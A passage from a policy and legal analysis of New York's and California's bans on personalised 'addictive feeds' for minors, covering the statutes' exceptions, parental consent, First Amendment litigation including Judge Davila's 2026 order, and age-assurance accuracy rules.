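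The advantage of this approach is that an inspector with access to the software can check which data it uses. There is no comparable test for the European Commission's demand that Meta make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

### The definition and its exceptions

New York's statute, published by the New York State Senate as *Section 1500*, defines an addictive feed as a service, or part of one, that shows multiple pieces of media generated or shared by users and recommends, selects or prioritises them based, "in whole or in part", on information linked to the user or the user's device. California's definition, in Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27000.5*, is nearly identical.

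Because of the words "in part", a platform can't avoid the ban by mixing other signals into its ranking. In the scoring formula from the toy example, a single prediction that draws on the user's history makes the whole feed count as addictive, however small its weight. The EU's proposed KIDS Act is much weaker on this point because it would only bar platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals.

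Without exceptions, the definition of an addictive feed would cover even a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with that user. New York's law has eight exceptions and California's has seven, and a platform may rely on more than one.

| What the platform uses or shows | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Information that is not persistently linked to the user or device and does not concern past interactions with other users' posts | Allowed | Allowed |
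| Searches | Allowed if the results respond only to a specific search | Allowed if the search terms are not persistently linked to the user or device |
| Privacy and accessibility settings, and technical information about the device | Allowed | Allowed, as are device signals about whether the user is a minor |
| Posts the user expressly asked for, or posts by accounts the user chose | Allowed, including posts in chosen pages and groups | Allowed if audio and video do not play automatically |
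| The user's requests to block such posts or move them up or down | Allowed | Allowed on the same condition |
| Private messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| The next item in an existing series from the same source | Allowed | Allowed if audio and video do not play automatically |
| Anything necessary to comply with the law | Allowed | Allowed |

A feed must meet both conditions of the first exception. Suppose Ines's 15-year-old cousin, Lena, lives in Albany, New York. An app could use the fact that it is evening when Lena opens it, if it then discarded that information. It could not use the fact that she has just watched a climbing video to the end, even if it deleted this information as soon as she closed the app, because that is a past interaction with someone else's post.

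New York's final rules write this exception into the definition of an addictive feed, according to *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. A feed is addictive if it relies on information persistently associated with the user or on the user's previous interactions with user-generated content. Interactions on other platforms count too, so an app cannot import Lena's history from elsewhere.

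The exception for followed accounts lets an app show users posts from the accounts they follow, but it doesn't allow every way of ordering those posts. An app may show Lena her friends' posts by date, but it is not allowed to rank them by how likely she is to reply, because that prediction uses other information about her. Ranking them by their total number of likes seems to be legal, since that number is the same for every user.

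Neither law clearly exempts recommendations based on a topic the user requests. If Lena tells an app that she wants more climbing videos, she has not named a post, an account or a group, and the preference the app stores is persistently associated with her. She could search for climbing each time, but a feed built on her stated interests might be illegal without a parent's consent. That would be odd, because in November 2026 the Commission asked TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the New York rules exclude recommendations made in response to "express and unambiguous requests for certain media", and the attorney general could read that phrase to include topics.

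Read literally, California's law lets an app autoplay the country's most popular videos to a teenager but not videos from the teenager's own friends. A stream of videos from accounts that Lena follows uses information about her, so it needs the exception for followed accounts, which doesn't apply if the videos play automatically. A stream of the most popular videos uses no information about her, so it needs no exception.

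### Which platforms New York covers

The New York Act applies to platforms on which an addictive feed is a "significant part" of the service, and it left the attorney general to write the detailed rules. The state released the rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027, 180 days after official publication.

The rules set the threshold at 20% of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six-month period. The state's announcement, *NYS Governor Hochul, AG James Announce Safe for Kids Act Rules*, also describes a share of time. Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) instead refers to 20% of "user traffic interactions", which could give a different result. Suppose people spend 30% of their time in an app watching personalised videos and the rest messaging friends, but make only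 10% of their taps while watching. The Act would then cover the app only if the measure is time.

The time measure suits video feeds better, because people can watch for an hour while hardly touching the screen. But it seems to count all active users, including adults. An app that teenagers use mainly for its feed could therefore stay below 20% if enough adults use it for something else.

Small platforms may be entirely exempt from New York's rules. The September 2025 draft exempted them, and EPIC, a privacy advocacy nonprofit, objected in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) that their feeds harm minors too. It suggested excusing small platforms from checking ages but requiring them to protect users they know to be minors. Vielkind's *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (2026) describes the final rules as applying to large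 platforms, which suggests that the state kept some exemption.

California's SB 976 exempts services on which users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews, and services whose feed is mainly for cloud storage. Amazon's store would probably be exempt, although it must offer a non-profiling option in the EU.

Both laws also affect adults. In New York, a platform must establish that a user is an adult before showing them a personalised feed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Summertime Developments in Social Media Laws Protecting Children* (2026). California has banned addictive feeds only for users the platform actually knows are minors, but from 1 January 2027 a platform must have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor before showing them such a feed, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. Adults whose age a platform has not established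 will therefore get the same feed as children.

EPIC wanted New York to state explicitly that platforms should turn addictive feeds off by default for everyone and check the age only of users who ask for them. Most people could then use the app without proving their age. New York would in effect have adopted the default that EU legislators rejected, with an age check added.

### What happens when a parent consents or refuses

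The minor has to ask for the personalised feed first, according to the state's announcement. The platform then tells the minor that the law requires a parent's consent and asks whether it may contact the parent. It must tell the parent, among other things, that the child can use the service without an addictive feed, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The parent has to pass an age check, and the platform must use a consent method that is reasonably likely to establish that the adult is the child's parent. Either the parent or the minor can withdraw consent at any time.

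Under this procedure, a company cannot ask parents for consent unless their child has asked for the feed. The rule will protect teenagers less if apps repeatedly prompt them to ask.

If the parent refuses, or the minor doesn't want to involve a parent, the platform may not deny the minor access. The state promised in its announcement that all users will still be able to reach the same content as before. Without this rule, a company could pressure parents by making consent a condition of having an account.

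But minors could have access to content without having a usable feed. The announcement gives search as an example of how minors must still be able to reach content, and EPIC warned that the draft did not clearly require platforms to replace the addictive feed with a non-addictive one. An app could then give Lena a search box and an empty home page, much like the one YouTube shows to users who turn off their history. EPIC also pointed out that the draft allowed companies to raise prices where necessary to comply with the restrictions on feeds and notifications. It is hard to see why compliance would require charging children more, but companies could use the exception to argue that it does.

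New York's attorney general can sue to stop violations and seek up to $5,000 for each one. If a court counted every affected minor as a separate violation, a platform that ignored the ban for 100,000 New York teenagers would face a penalty of up to $500 million.

### California's default settings

Consent lifts New York's restriction entirely. In California, the child of a consenting parent still gets limits by default. SB 976 requires platforms to give parents a set of controls and to report each year on their use, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. Section 27002 of the state's Health and Safety Code contains the main ones:

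- The child can use the addictive feed for one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit.
- The child's account is private, so only users connected to the child can see or respond to what the child posts.
- The app hides the number of likes and similar feedback on posts in the addictive feed.
- Parents can have the app open on a feed that uses no information about the child except age.

New York also bans notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent. California's ban covers the same hours, plus 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May. A federal judge blocked California's notification ban in December 2024, and an appeals court blocked the state's rule on likes in September 2025.

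The one-hour limit applies only to the addictive feed. A child who reaches it can keep scrolling through followed accounts or popular videos.

Making the limit a default was probably a good decision. *Measuring Risk* (2026), by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined internal Meta and TikTok documents made public through US lawsuits. Very few minors used safety features such as screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls, and for many features the share was below 2%. If parents are equally unlikely to change California's settings, most children with parental consent will keep the one-hour limit. The comparison is loose, though, because parents giving consent are already paying attention to the app and may raise the limit at the same time.

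### What other states restrict

Most other states have regulated accounts, time or design features rather than the data used to rank feeds. Vermont's law is the most similar to those of New York and California. The table shows where state laws stood at the end of 2025.

| State | Restriction | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Platforms must disable autoplay, infinite scroll and push notifications on minors' accounts | A federal judge had blocked the law in September 2024 |
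| Florida | No accounts for children under 14, and parental consent at 14 and 15, on platforms that combine recommendation algorithms with features such as infinite scroll | An appeals court had allowed enforcement in November 2025 while the case continued |
| Connecticut | Services may not use design features that significantly increase minors' use | In force since October 2024, with a stricter version due in July 2026 |
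| Virginia | One hour a day on each social media service for users under 16, unless a parent changes it | Due to take effect on 1 January 2026, with a lawsuit pending |
| Nebraska | Services must give children tools to limit their time and control personalised recommendations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2026 |
| Vermont | Limits on using minors' personal data to select or rank media | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

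Virginia's limit is similar to California's but covers the whole service, so a teenager could not avoid it by switching from the personalised feed to a chronological one.

An earlier California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code, requires businesses to assess whether their algorithms could harm minors. Courts blocked it, but it inspired a wave of laws elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Sets Example for How US Can Weaken Algorithms Targeting Kids*. The code's duty to assess risks is closer to the DSA's than to the ban in SB 976.

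Lawsuits have decided the fate of many of these laws. NetChoice, a trade association that represents large platforms and has brought most of the suits, calls such restrictions "categorically unconstitutional" in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*.

### Four feeds under four laws

New York and California forbid certain feeds for minors without parental consent. The EU's DSA and China's rules on recommendation algorithms allow all four feeds below as long as users can opt out, so for the EU and China the table shows which feeds a platform could offer to someone who has opted out. For New York and California, "region" means the state.

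| Feed | New York: legal for a minor without consent? | California: legal for a minor without consent? | EU: valid as the non-profiling option? | China: valid after the user switches off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, newest first | Yes | Yes, if audio and video do not play automatically | Yes | Probably |
| Most popular posts in the region | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes, on the easier of two routes |
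| Ranked by behaviour in the current session | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Ranked by watch history | No | No | No | No |

To show Lena what is popular in New York, the app has to use her location, which is information associated with her or her phone. The app could probably rely on the exception for technical information about the device, or on the one for information that it does not keep. EPIC asked the attorney general to count location as technical information only when an app uses it to work out whether the law applies to a user. Under that narrower reading, the app would have to look up her location at each visit and then discard it. A list of the most popular posts in the whole country avoids the problem.

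Repeated posts are a more practical difficulty. Most feeds, including X's, leave out posts the user has already seen, but a list of seen posts is a record of past interactions. On a strict reading, an app that removed them from Lena's popular feed would be selecting posts based on her behaviour, so it would have to show her the same popular posts at every visit until others replaced them. The attorney general would be unlikely to sue over this, but it shows how a definition based on data can cover harmless uses.

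In the EU, ranking a feed by what the user does in the current session is probably profiling. A company could argue that it uses only anonymous data, but that would be hard to defend if the user has logged in. The argument is weaker in New York and California, where the laws cover ranking based on past interactions whether or not the platform stores them.

In China, the easier way to comply only requires a company to stop targeting users by their individual characteristics, and a feed of popular posts meets that requirement. The rules do not define individual characteristics, so it is uncertain whether a few minutes of a user's behaviour would count.

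### How a legal feed can still hold attention

A platform can keep its scoring formula and replace each prediction about Lena with an average across all users:

score(*p*) = *w*₁ × R₁(*p*) + *w*₂ × R₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ × Rₙ(*p*)

Here each R is the share of all viewers who liked post *p*, replied to it or watched it to the end, and the weights stay the same. The formula no longer contains information about the individual user, so neither definition covers it, but it still ranks whatever keeps people watching higher. The feed would be less accurate for someone with unusual interests, but it might work nearly as well for a teenager with common ones.

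Weight-loss videos took over Ines's feed because the app responded to which videos she finished. Lena's feed uses an average that does not respond to any one person, so it cannot pull a vulnerable teenager into a stream of ever more similar videos. But if weight-loss videos are popular with everyone, Lena will see many of them whether or not she lingers on them.

California's law may allow feeds ranked for minors as a group. Its exceptions cover device signals about whether the user is a minor, so a platform could arguably use such a signal to show teenagers whatever other teenagers finish most often. New York's law has no equivalent exception. According to Tech Policy Press' *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act*, it appears to cover demographic data as well as past engagement, which would rule out ranking by age group.

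The SAFE for Kids Act does not restrict infinite scroll or autoplay, two of the four features that the Commission objected to at TikTok and Meta. A separate New York law on warning labels covers both, defining an "addictive feature" as an addictive feed, autoplay or infinite scroll (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1520*). A feed of popular posts with infinite scroll and autoplay may therefore require a warning in New York but not a parent's consent.

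Platforms could also personalise what surrounds the feed. If an app uses Lena's history to suggest accounts and she follows 50 of them, it can legally show her their posts in time order because she asked for them. Neither statute makes clear whether a list of suggested accounts counts as "multiple pieces of media", which determines whether the suggestions themselves are an addictive feed.

The New York and California laws cover only media that users generate or share, so a streaming service may still recommend its own films based on watch history. A social network that filled its feed with videos made by its own staff or software would seem to be exempt too. New York's definition of media, unlike California's, leaves out audio, so an app for amateur podcasts could personalise its feed for minors in New York but not in California.

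A platform could keep its addictive feed and still escape New York's Act by reducing the share of time users spend on that feed to below the Act's threshold. If users spend 30 of their 120 minutes a day on the personalised feed, its share is 25%. If the company moves ten of those minutes to a tab for followed accounts, the share falls to about 17%, and the Act no longer applies. The company could then show minors the personalised feed without asking their parents, even though they spend as long in the app as before.

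## Can US states restrict feeds without violating free speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech, and the platforms argue that ordering a feed is their speech. If they are right, the bans in New York and California may be unconstitutional. By early December 2026 the courts had mostly sided with California. In August a federal judge held that the personalised feeds of Meta, Google and TikTok probably express no message. The companies have appealed, and no appeals court has yet decided whether any particular platform's feed expresses a message.

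### When arranging other people's words is speech

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from election candidates they had criticised. The Court held that choosing what goes into a newspaper is a form of expression. In 1995 it held that Massachusetts could not make the organisers of a parade include a group whose message they did not want to convey. Platforms compare themselves to the newspaper editor and the parade organiser, while states compare them to a phone company, which carries calls without expressing anything.

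How much a state has to prove depends on whether its law restricts speech and whether it does so because of the speech's content. If a law doesn't restrict speech, the state only needs a rational reason for it, and judges barely look at the evidence. If the law restricts speech regardless of its content, judges apply "intermediate scrutiny", which requires the law to serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. If the law singles out speech because of its content, they apply "strict scrutiny", which few laws survive because it requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means available.

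### What Moody v. NetChoice left open

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how the largest platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice challenged both, and two appeals courts reached opposite results. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had properly analysed NetChoice's facial challenge, a claim that a law is invalid in general. To win such a challenge, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. An as-applied challenge concerns only what the law does to one company.

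The majority nevertheless said that Facebook and YouTube express something when they apply their own content standards to their main feeds, much as an editor does. But in a footnote, it declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online" and ignore independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that simply shows users whatever it predicts they will like.

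SB 976 falls largely within this gap. It lets companies remove posts they dislike and restricts only their use of information about a minor to choose posts. But most feeds apply the company's content rules and then rank the remaining posts by predicted engagement, so they match neither description in *Moody* exactly.

### The first case against SB 976

NetChoice sued before California's law took effect. On 31 December 2024, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the limits on notifications and the duty to disclose each year how many minors use a service (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). California did not appeal on either point. Davila refused to block the feed ban because NetChoice had not shown that most or all of the feeds it covers are expressive.

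Davila still thought the question serious enough to halt the whole law until 1 February 2025 so that NetChoice could appeal. In an order published by FindLaw, he called the free speech issues "novel, difficult, and important". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then extended the halt until it had decided the appeal. According to Courthouse News, this protected NetChoice's member companies. TikTok is not a member, so California could arguably have enforced the law against it.

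On 9 September 2025, Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the Ninth Circuit in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* that some personalised feeds may be expressive and others may not. A judge has to examine how each feed works and decide how far it conveys the platform's own message rather than reflecting what users seem to want. NetChoice could not bring these feed-by-feed challenges on behalf of its members, and it had not shown that the law was unconstitutional in enough cases to win a facial challenge.

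The judges decided three other points:

- They blocked the rule that hides the number of likes on posts in a child's feed. They found it content-based, and it failed strict scrutiny. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation*, the judges thought that California could have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters instead.
- They upheld the rule that makes children's accounts private by default, which they found content-neutral. It survived intermediate scrutiny.
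- They considered it too early to judge the age checks, because the attorney general had not yet written the rules for them.

California may therefore be able to restrict which posts a 14-year-old sees in a feed, but not hide the like counts underneath them. This follows from the way US courts treat speech. A like count is information, and a law that hides it targets that information directly, whereas the feed ban applies to posts on any subject.

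The California Attorney General's office welcomed a ruling that let most of the law take effect (*Attorney General Bonta Secures Early Win Defending Law Protecting Children*, 2025). Meta, Google and TikTok then each filed an as-applied challenge with details of their own feeds. They challenged the feed ban, the default limit of one hour a day, and the requirement that parents be able to choose a feed that uses no information about the child except age.

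### Judge Davila's order of August 2026

Davila rejected all three motions on 5 August 2026 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Each company had said that its feed conveys a message. Google said its message was that the user will probably find the videos on YouTube interesting and enriching, and Meta said its message was that its services reflect each user's interests.

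The state's lawyers described such a message as the sentence "we are showing you ___ because we think it will interest you", in which a model, rather than the company, fills in the blank using the user's own history. Davila agreed, and concluded that the feed is "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. Meta's sworn statement describes essentially the scoring formula from the toy example.

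Davila gave the example of a run of cat videos. A platform shows them because the user has finished similar videos before, not because its managers think cats are good animals or these videos are especially funny. If managers promoted cats to everyone, they would annoy some users and work against their own goal.

In Davila's view, content moderation differs from ranking because it involves moral judgments. When Meta bans hate speech, people at Meta have decided that hate speech is bad and written that into one of 23 policies. All three companies also remove forbidden posts before their models rank the rest, so Davila thought a court could treat the two stages separately. SB 976 doesn't regulate moderation, and unlike the Florida law in *Tornillo*, it doesn't require anyone to publish anything.

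The companies replied that people design and monitor the ranking stage too, and decide, for example, that it should maximise engagement. Davila answered that human involvement cannot turn something without a message into speech, and that choosing engagement as a goal does not convey a message.

They also relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using doctors' prescribing data for marketing. They argued that if a sales representative may use data to tailor a pitch, a platform may use it to tailor a feed. Davila accepted that data can make a message more persuasive, but said the sales representative already had a message.

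Judge Davila decided only whether the companies were likely to win, and he noted that further evidence could still show the provisions to be unconstitutional. EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the state, overstated the ruling when it announced that he had told the companies their features "are not 1A speech" (EPIC (2026)).

### Is a feed really a mirror?

The easiest defense of Davila's conclusion is that SB 976 removes predictions about a particular minor from the scoring formula but leaves the company's weights and content rules alone. Instagram could still put climbing videos at the top of every user's feed to express the view that climbing is good for people, but it could not use the fact that Lena watched one yesterday to move them to the top of hers.

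The mirror is a poor comparison because a company can reorder a feed when nothing about the user has changed, as it did in the toy example by changing a single weight in Ines's feed. Facebook's 2018 decision to favour friends and family over media was a judgment about whose posts matter, which is close to what an editor does. A feed that can narrow as Ines's did with weight-loss videos also does more than pass posts along, although Davila agreed with the state that feeds work like "dumb pipes", which emit whatever goes into them.

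A feed isn't speech just because it responds to users and is carefully tuned. A slot machine also responds to the player, and its designers tune it carefully, but few people would say its payouts express an opinion. California doesn't need to show that feeds are passive, but it does need to show that the company takes no view of the posts its feed promotes. The companies' own descriptions of their systems mostly support this.

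The order may be weakest in how it handles the word "solely" in the *Moody* footnote. Meta argued that the footnote can't apply to Facebook, whose feed does follow content standards. Davila replied that one moderation decision doesn't make the whole feed expressive. That is sensible, since otherwise a company could protect any feature by adding a moderation step. But moderation and ranking are less separate than he suggests. Platforms use their standards to demote some posts without removing them, probably during ranking. The Supreme Court also knew that the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube were personalised when it called content choices in them expressive. The Ninth Circuit could accept Davila's split between moderation and ranking, but *Moody* doesn't require it to.

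### Teenagers' right to receive speech

The First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information. Google and TikTok argued that a search box can't replace recommendations on services as large as theirs. YouTube, for example, hosts 20 billion videos. Davila answered that the law doesn't remove anything from a platform and that minors can still search for what they want.

In September the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation made this argument on behalf of young people in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. Mackey (2026) writes in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* that the litigation had focused mostly on the companies' rights, but that the law also limits teenagers' ability to use the internet to its full potential.

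This argument seems stronger than Davila allowed. He distinguished an earlier case about scrambled television channels partly because nobody there disputed that the First Amendment protected the programmes, but nobody disputes that it protects YouTube videos either. Even if YouTube expresses nothing by ranking videos, the people who made them are speaking, and the ranking determines whether teenagers find them. Search doesn't fully solve this, because Lena can't search for a subject she has never heard of. Young people who post videos also have an interest here. A 16-year-old climber with 50 followers may depend on recommendations to reach other teenagers, and a list of the most popular posts is unlikely to include her.

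The state's best reply is that the law leaves minors many ways to find content. Lena can follow accounts, join groups, search and look at what is popular, and her parents can restore the personalised feed. Her burden is much lighter than the one in the television case, where most cable operators complied by showing nothing on the affected channels for two-thirds of the day. But this reply argues that the burden is justified, which Davila never required the state to show.

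### The evidence of harm that nobody weighed

Because Davila found no speech to protect, he did not choose a level of scrutiny or examine whether feeds harm children, so his ruling is not evidence that the law will help anyone. In the background to his order, he mentions the state legislature's findings, including that about 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds use social media and that more than a third say they use it constantly. These figures don't show that personalisation causes harm, or that teenagers would be better off with a feed of popular videos.

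If the Ninth Circuit decides that the feeds are speech, California will have to justify restricting them. In the 2024 case, Davila found the definition of an addictive feed content-neutral, which would lead to intermediate scrutiny, the test that the state's private-account rule passed. California would be much more likely to lose under strict scrutiny. Its like-count rule failed that test because voluntary filters were a milder alternative. The companies could likewise argue that the off switch the EU requires is a milder alternative to a ban. California could answer that almost no minors use such controls, as internal documents studied by the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggest.

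### The appeal and the companies' compliance

The companies asked Davila to pause the law while they appealed. California objected that they had offered no new arguments or evidence (MLex, *California opposes pausing enforcement of addictive-feed law*, 2026). Davila refused on 21 August, writing that the companies had not shown "irreparable harm" from complying during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). He had halted the same law for NetChoice in January 2025. US courts usually treat even a short loss of free speech as irreparable, so his finding that the feeds are probably not speech also weakened the companies' case for a pause.

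On 10 September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement (MediaPost, *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations*, 2026). The state replied on 6 October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026). The judges could uphold the law because of these harms even if they reject the mirror argument. They do not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

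It is unclear what the companies changed for Californian minors in the meantime. The sworn statements that Davila discusses mostly describe how the feeds work, but they also indicate what compliance would involve. The companies could keep the first stage, which removes forbidden posts, but the models that predict what a user will do would have to stop using data about minors whose parents have not consented. YouTube's engineering chief said the law would also make it harder to show children videos suited to their age. Davila doubted this, because the law exempts signals about whether a user is a minor.

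The engineering may be easier than the lawsuits suggest. All three companies already offer non-profiling options in Europe, though YouTube would have more to do because its version leaves the home page blank. The companies would mostly lose time that teenagers spend on the feed, which is what the state wants to reduce.

Meta has accepted some limits through a settlement. Its August 2026 agreement with California included many of the teen protections it now describes as better than a feed ban, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban*.

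### California's second law

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1709 (AB 1709) on 10 September 2026, before the appeal was decided. The law bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16 from 1 January 2027, and companies could be fined up to $50,000 for each affected child. Meta sued on 4 November, and Google and TikTok also sued (Patton, 2026, *Meta, Google and TikTok Sue to Block California Law Protecting Minors*).

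Meta repeats its free speech argument and adds a new one based on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta says the law also stops states from punishing a platform for how it displays those posts. This argument could succeed even if feeds are not speech, because federal law overrides conflicting state law.

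The two arguments partly conflict, because if a feed is Meta's own speech, it is harder to say that Meta only displays what others have written. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, discusses this trade-off. If a feature loses Section 230 protection because it adds something of the platform's own, it should in theory gain protection as the platform's expression. Davila's order calls this into question, and a platform could end up with neither protection. Meta can still make both arguments consistently, since a newspaper editor who arranges other people's articles expresses a view and also publishes what others wrote.

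According to Rijo, Meta did not challenge the part of the law that requires platforms to verify every user's age before showing them the restricted features. Meta asked for a judge in San Francisco or Oakland, while Davila sits in San Jose. Another judge of the same court would not have to follow Davila's ruling.

### Other states, and the time lost to litigation

Courts elsewhere have mostly ruled on design features or accounts, not ranking, so they have not had to decide whether a feed is speech. In Utah, a federal judge found in September 2024 that the state's law defined social media by the content of its users' speech, so he applied strict scrutiny. He held that the state had not shown a clear causal link between social media and poor mental health in minors. In Florida, the appeals court that allowed enforcement in November 2025 considered the law content-neutral and applied intermediate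 scrutiny. The outcomes therefore depended heavily on how the judges classified each law before they looked at the evidence.

The Ninth Circuit has also become more sceptical of attempts to stop a whole law. Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court threw out most of an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code because NetChoice was unlikely to prove the code invalid on its face. Since *Moody*, companies have had a stronger reason to sue individually, which takes longer and forces them to explain their algorithms in court.

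| Law | What happened in court | Time out of force because of litigation |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 976: feed ban, one-hour limit and private accounts | The Ninth Circuit halted them during the first appeal, and later attempts to block them failed | At least eight months, from January to September 2025 |
| California SB 976: limits on notifications and annual disclosure | Davila blocked them in December 2024, and the state did not appeal | About 23 months by December 2026, and continuing |
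| California SB 976: hidden like counts | The Ninth Circuit halted the rule with the rest of the law, then ordered Davila to block it | About 23 months by December 2026, and continuing |
| Utah's ban on autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications for minors | A federal judge blocked it in September 2024 | At least 15 months, to the end of 2025 |
| Florida's limits on accounts for under-16s | A federal judge blocked them in June 2025, and an appeals court allowed them in November | Nearly six months |
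| New York SAFE for Kids Act | No lawsuit appears to have been filed | None |

The first figure is a minimum. An appeals court's ruling normally takes formal effect at least three weeks after the judges announce it, and the companies' own lawsuits left the feed ban's future uncertain until August 2026.

New York's ban has not taken effect yet because the attorney general took more than two years to write the rules, not because of litigation. It will start 31 months after the governor signed the law. A challenge to it would go to the Second Circuit appeals court, which does not have to follow the Ninth. If the two disagreed, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to decide the question it left open in *Moody*.

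## How do platforms know who is a minor, and how are the checks avoided?

The feed bans in New York and California protect Lena, the 15-year-old in Albany, only if the app identifies her as a minor. If it classifies her as 25, she gets the same personalised feed as any adult. The NYC Health Department (2025) told the state's attorney general that New York needed clear and feasible age-assurance requirements to implement its ban effectively.

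### Actual knowledge and the duty to check

Until the end of 2026, California forbids addictive feeds only when the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a minor. A company that asks for a date of birth and believes the answer will usually comply with the law. The rule gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors, because they have to change the feeds of only the minors they identify.

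From 1 January 2027 in California and 25 January in New York, a platform must treat users as minors until it establishes that they are adults. A company that doesn't check users' ages will lose viewing time from adults as well as minors.

The duty gives companies a reason to prefer weak age checks that let minors through. A state that imposes it therefore also has to define how good the check must be and what evidence of age the company may ignore. According to Mondaq's *AGs Fight to Keep Kids Safe*, New York's draft rules treated a company as knowing a user's age if it held commercial data that would reveal the age when run through an age check. California's draft takes a similar approach. If an app's advertising system treats Lena as a schoolgirl, the company could not reasonably accept that she is 25.

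### New York's standards

New York's attorney general did not prescribe a technology. ZwillGen describes three kinds of method that platforms may use:

- Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural characteristic, for example in a selfie or a voice recording.
- Age inference draws a conclusion from other verified information, such as activity on the platform or data linked to an email address.
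- Age verification relies on official identification or records, such as a passport.

At least one method must work without a government identity document, and so must at least one way to appeal, according to Inside Privacy. The rules also cap the share of minors that a method may wrongly pass as adults. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives the limits:

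| Age of the minor | Maximum share wrongly passed as adults |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0.1% |
| 8 to 13 | 1% |
| 14 and 15 | 2% |
| 16 | 8% |
| 17 | 15% |

These rates exclude users who refuse to provide data and cases where the result is inconclusive. A method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to circumvent it, and an accredited outside body must test and certify it every year.

*Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026), a notice by the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), describes ACCS as the only accredited body currently certifying against the two international standards it lists for New York. ACCS advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of the rules' publication to have the best chance of finishing in time. A platform without a certified age-check method in January would have to treat its New York users as minors.

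Certifiers also test how a method encrypts, separates and deletes personal data. But platforms must keep records for at least five years, including the user's age status, the date of the decision and the method used. Even if the app deletes Lena's selfie, it will keep a record that it classified her as a minor. Platforms must also count each month how many users tried each method and how many they refused adult status for circumventing it. These counts could be good evidence on avoidance if the state publishes them.

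### California's unfinished rules

California published its draft rules on 15 May 2026. In late November the state was still reviewing public comments, according to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Another state office then has 30 working days to review the final text, so the rules may well miss 1 January. The duty to check ages comes from the statute and starts on that day even if the rules are late.

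The California Department of Justice's *Initial Statement of Reasons* explains that a method must be "reasonably effective" at identifying minors and must produce measurable, consistent results, but the draft sets no maximum error rate. Companies would have to publish a report on their methods, including figures on how well the methods identify minors. New York's standard is easier to enforce, but California's would let parents and researchers compare apps.

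The draft is more specific about what doesn't count as a reasonable determination that someone is an adult. A company may not rely on:

- a user's own statement of age, or terms of service that exclude minors;
- payment methods that minors can also use;
- a face scan without safeguards against photos, recorded videos and digitally altered faces;
- a check with an inconclusive result.

Companies would have to offer an alternative to government identification. Users could appeal and would get a written explanation of the decision. Companies would have to collect only the data needed for the check, use it for nothing else and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

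### Why accurate checks refuse many young adults

A stricter check lets fewer minors through but refuses more adults. The best facial age estimation algorithms tested by NIST, the US standards agency, had a more than 25% chance of judging a 17-year-old to be 18 or over, according to *New York Office of the Attorney General’s Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE)* (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025). New York allows at most 15%. A supplier can meet this limit by raising the pass mark, for example by requiring users to look at least 21, but many people aged 18 to 20 will then fail.

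In an Australian government trial cited by Rescorla and Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, facial age estimation wrongly refused 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds, 32% of 20-year-olds and 11% of 21-year-olds, but nobody aged 22 or over. Other methods fail for different reasons. One supplier's email-based check missed between 11% and 25% of adults under 30, by its own figures. In a 2020 survey, an estimated 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 had no valid government photo ID.

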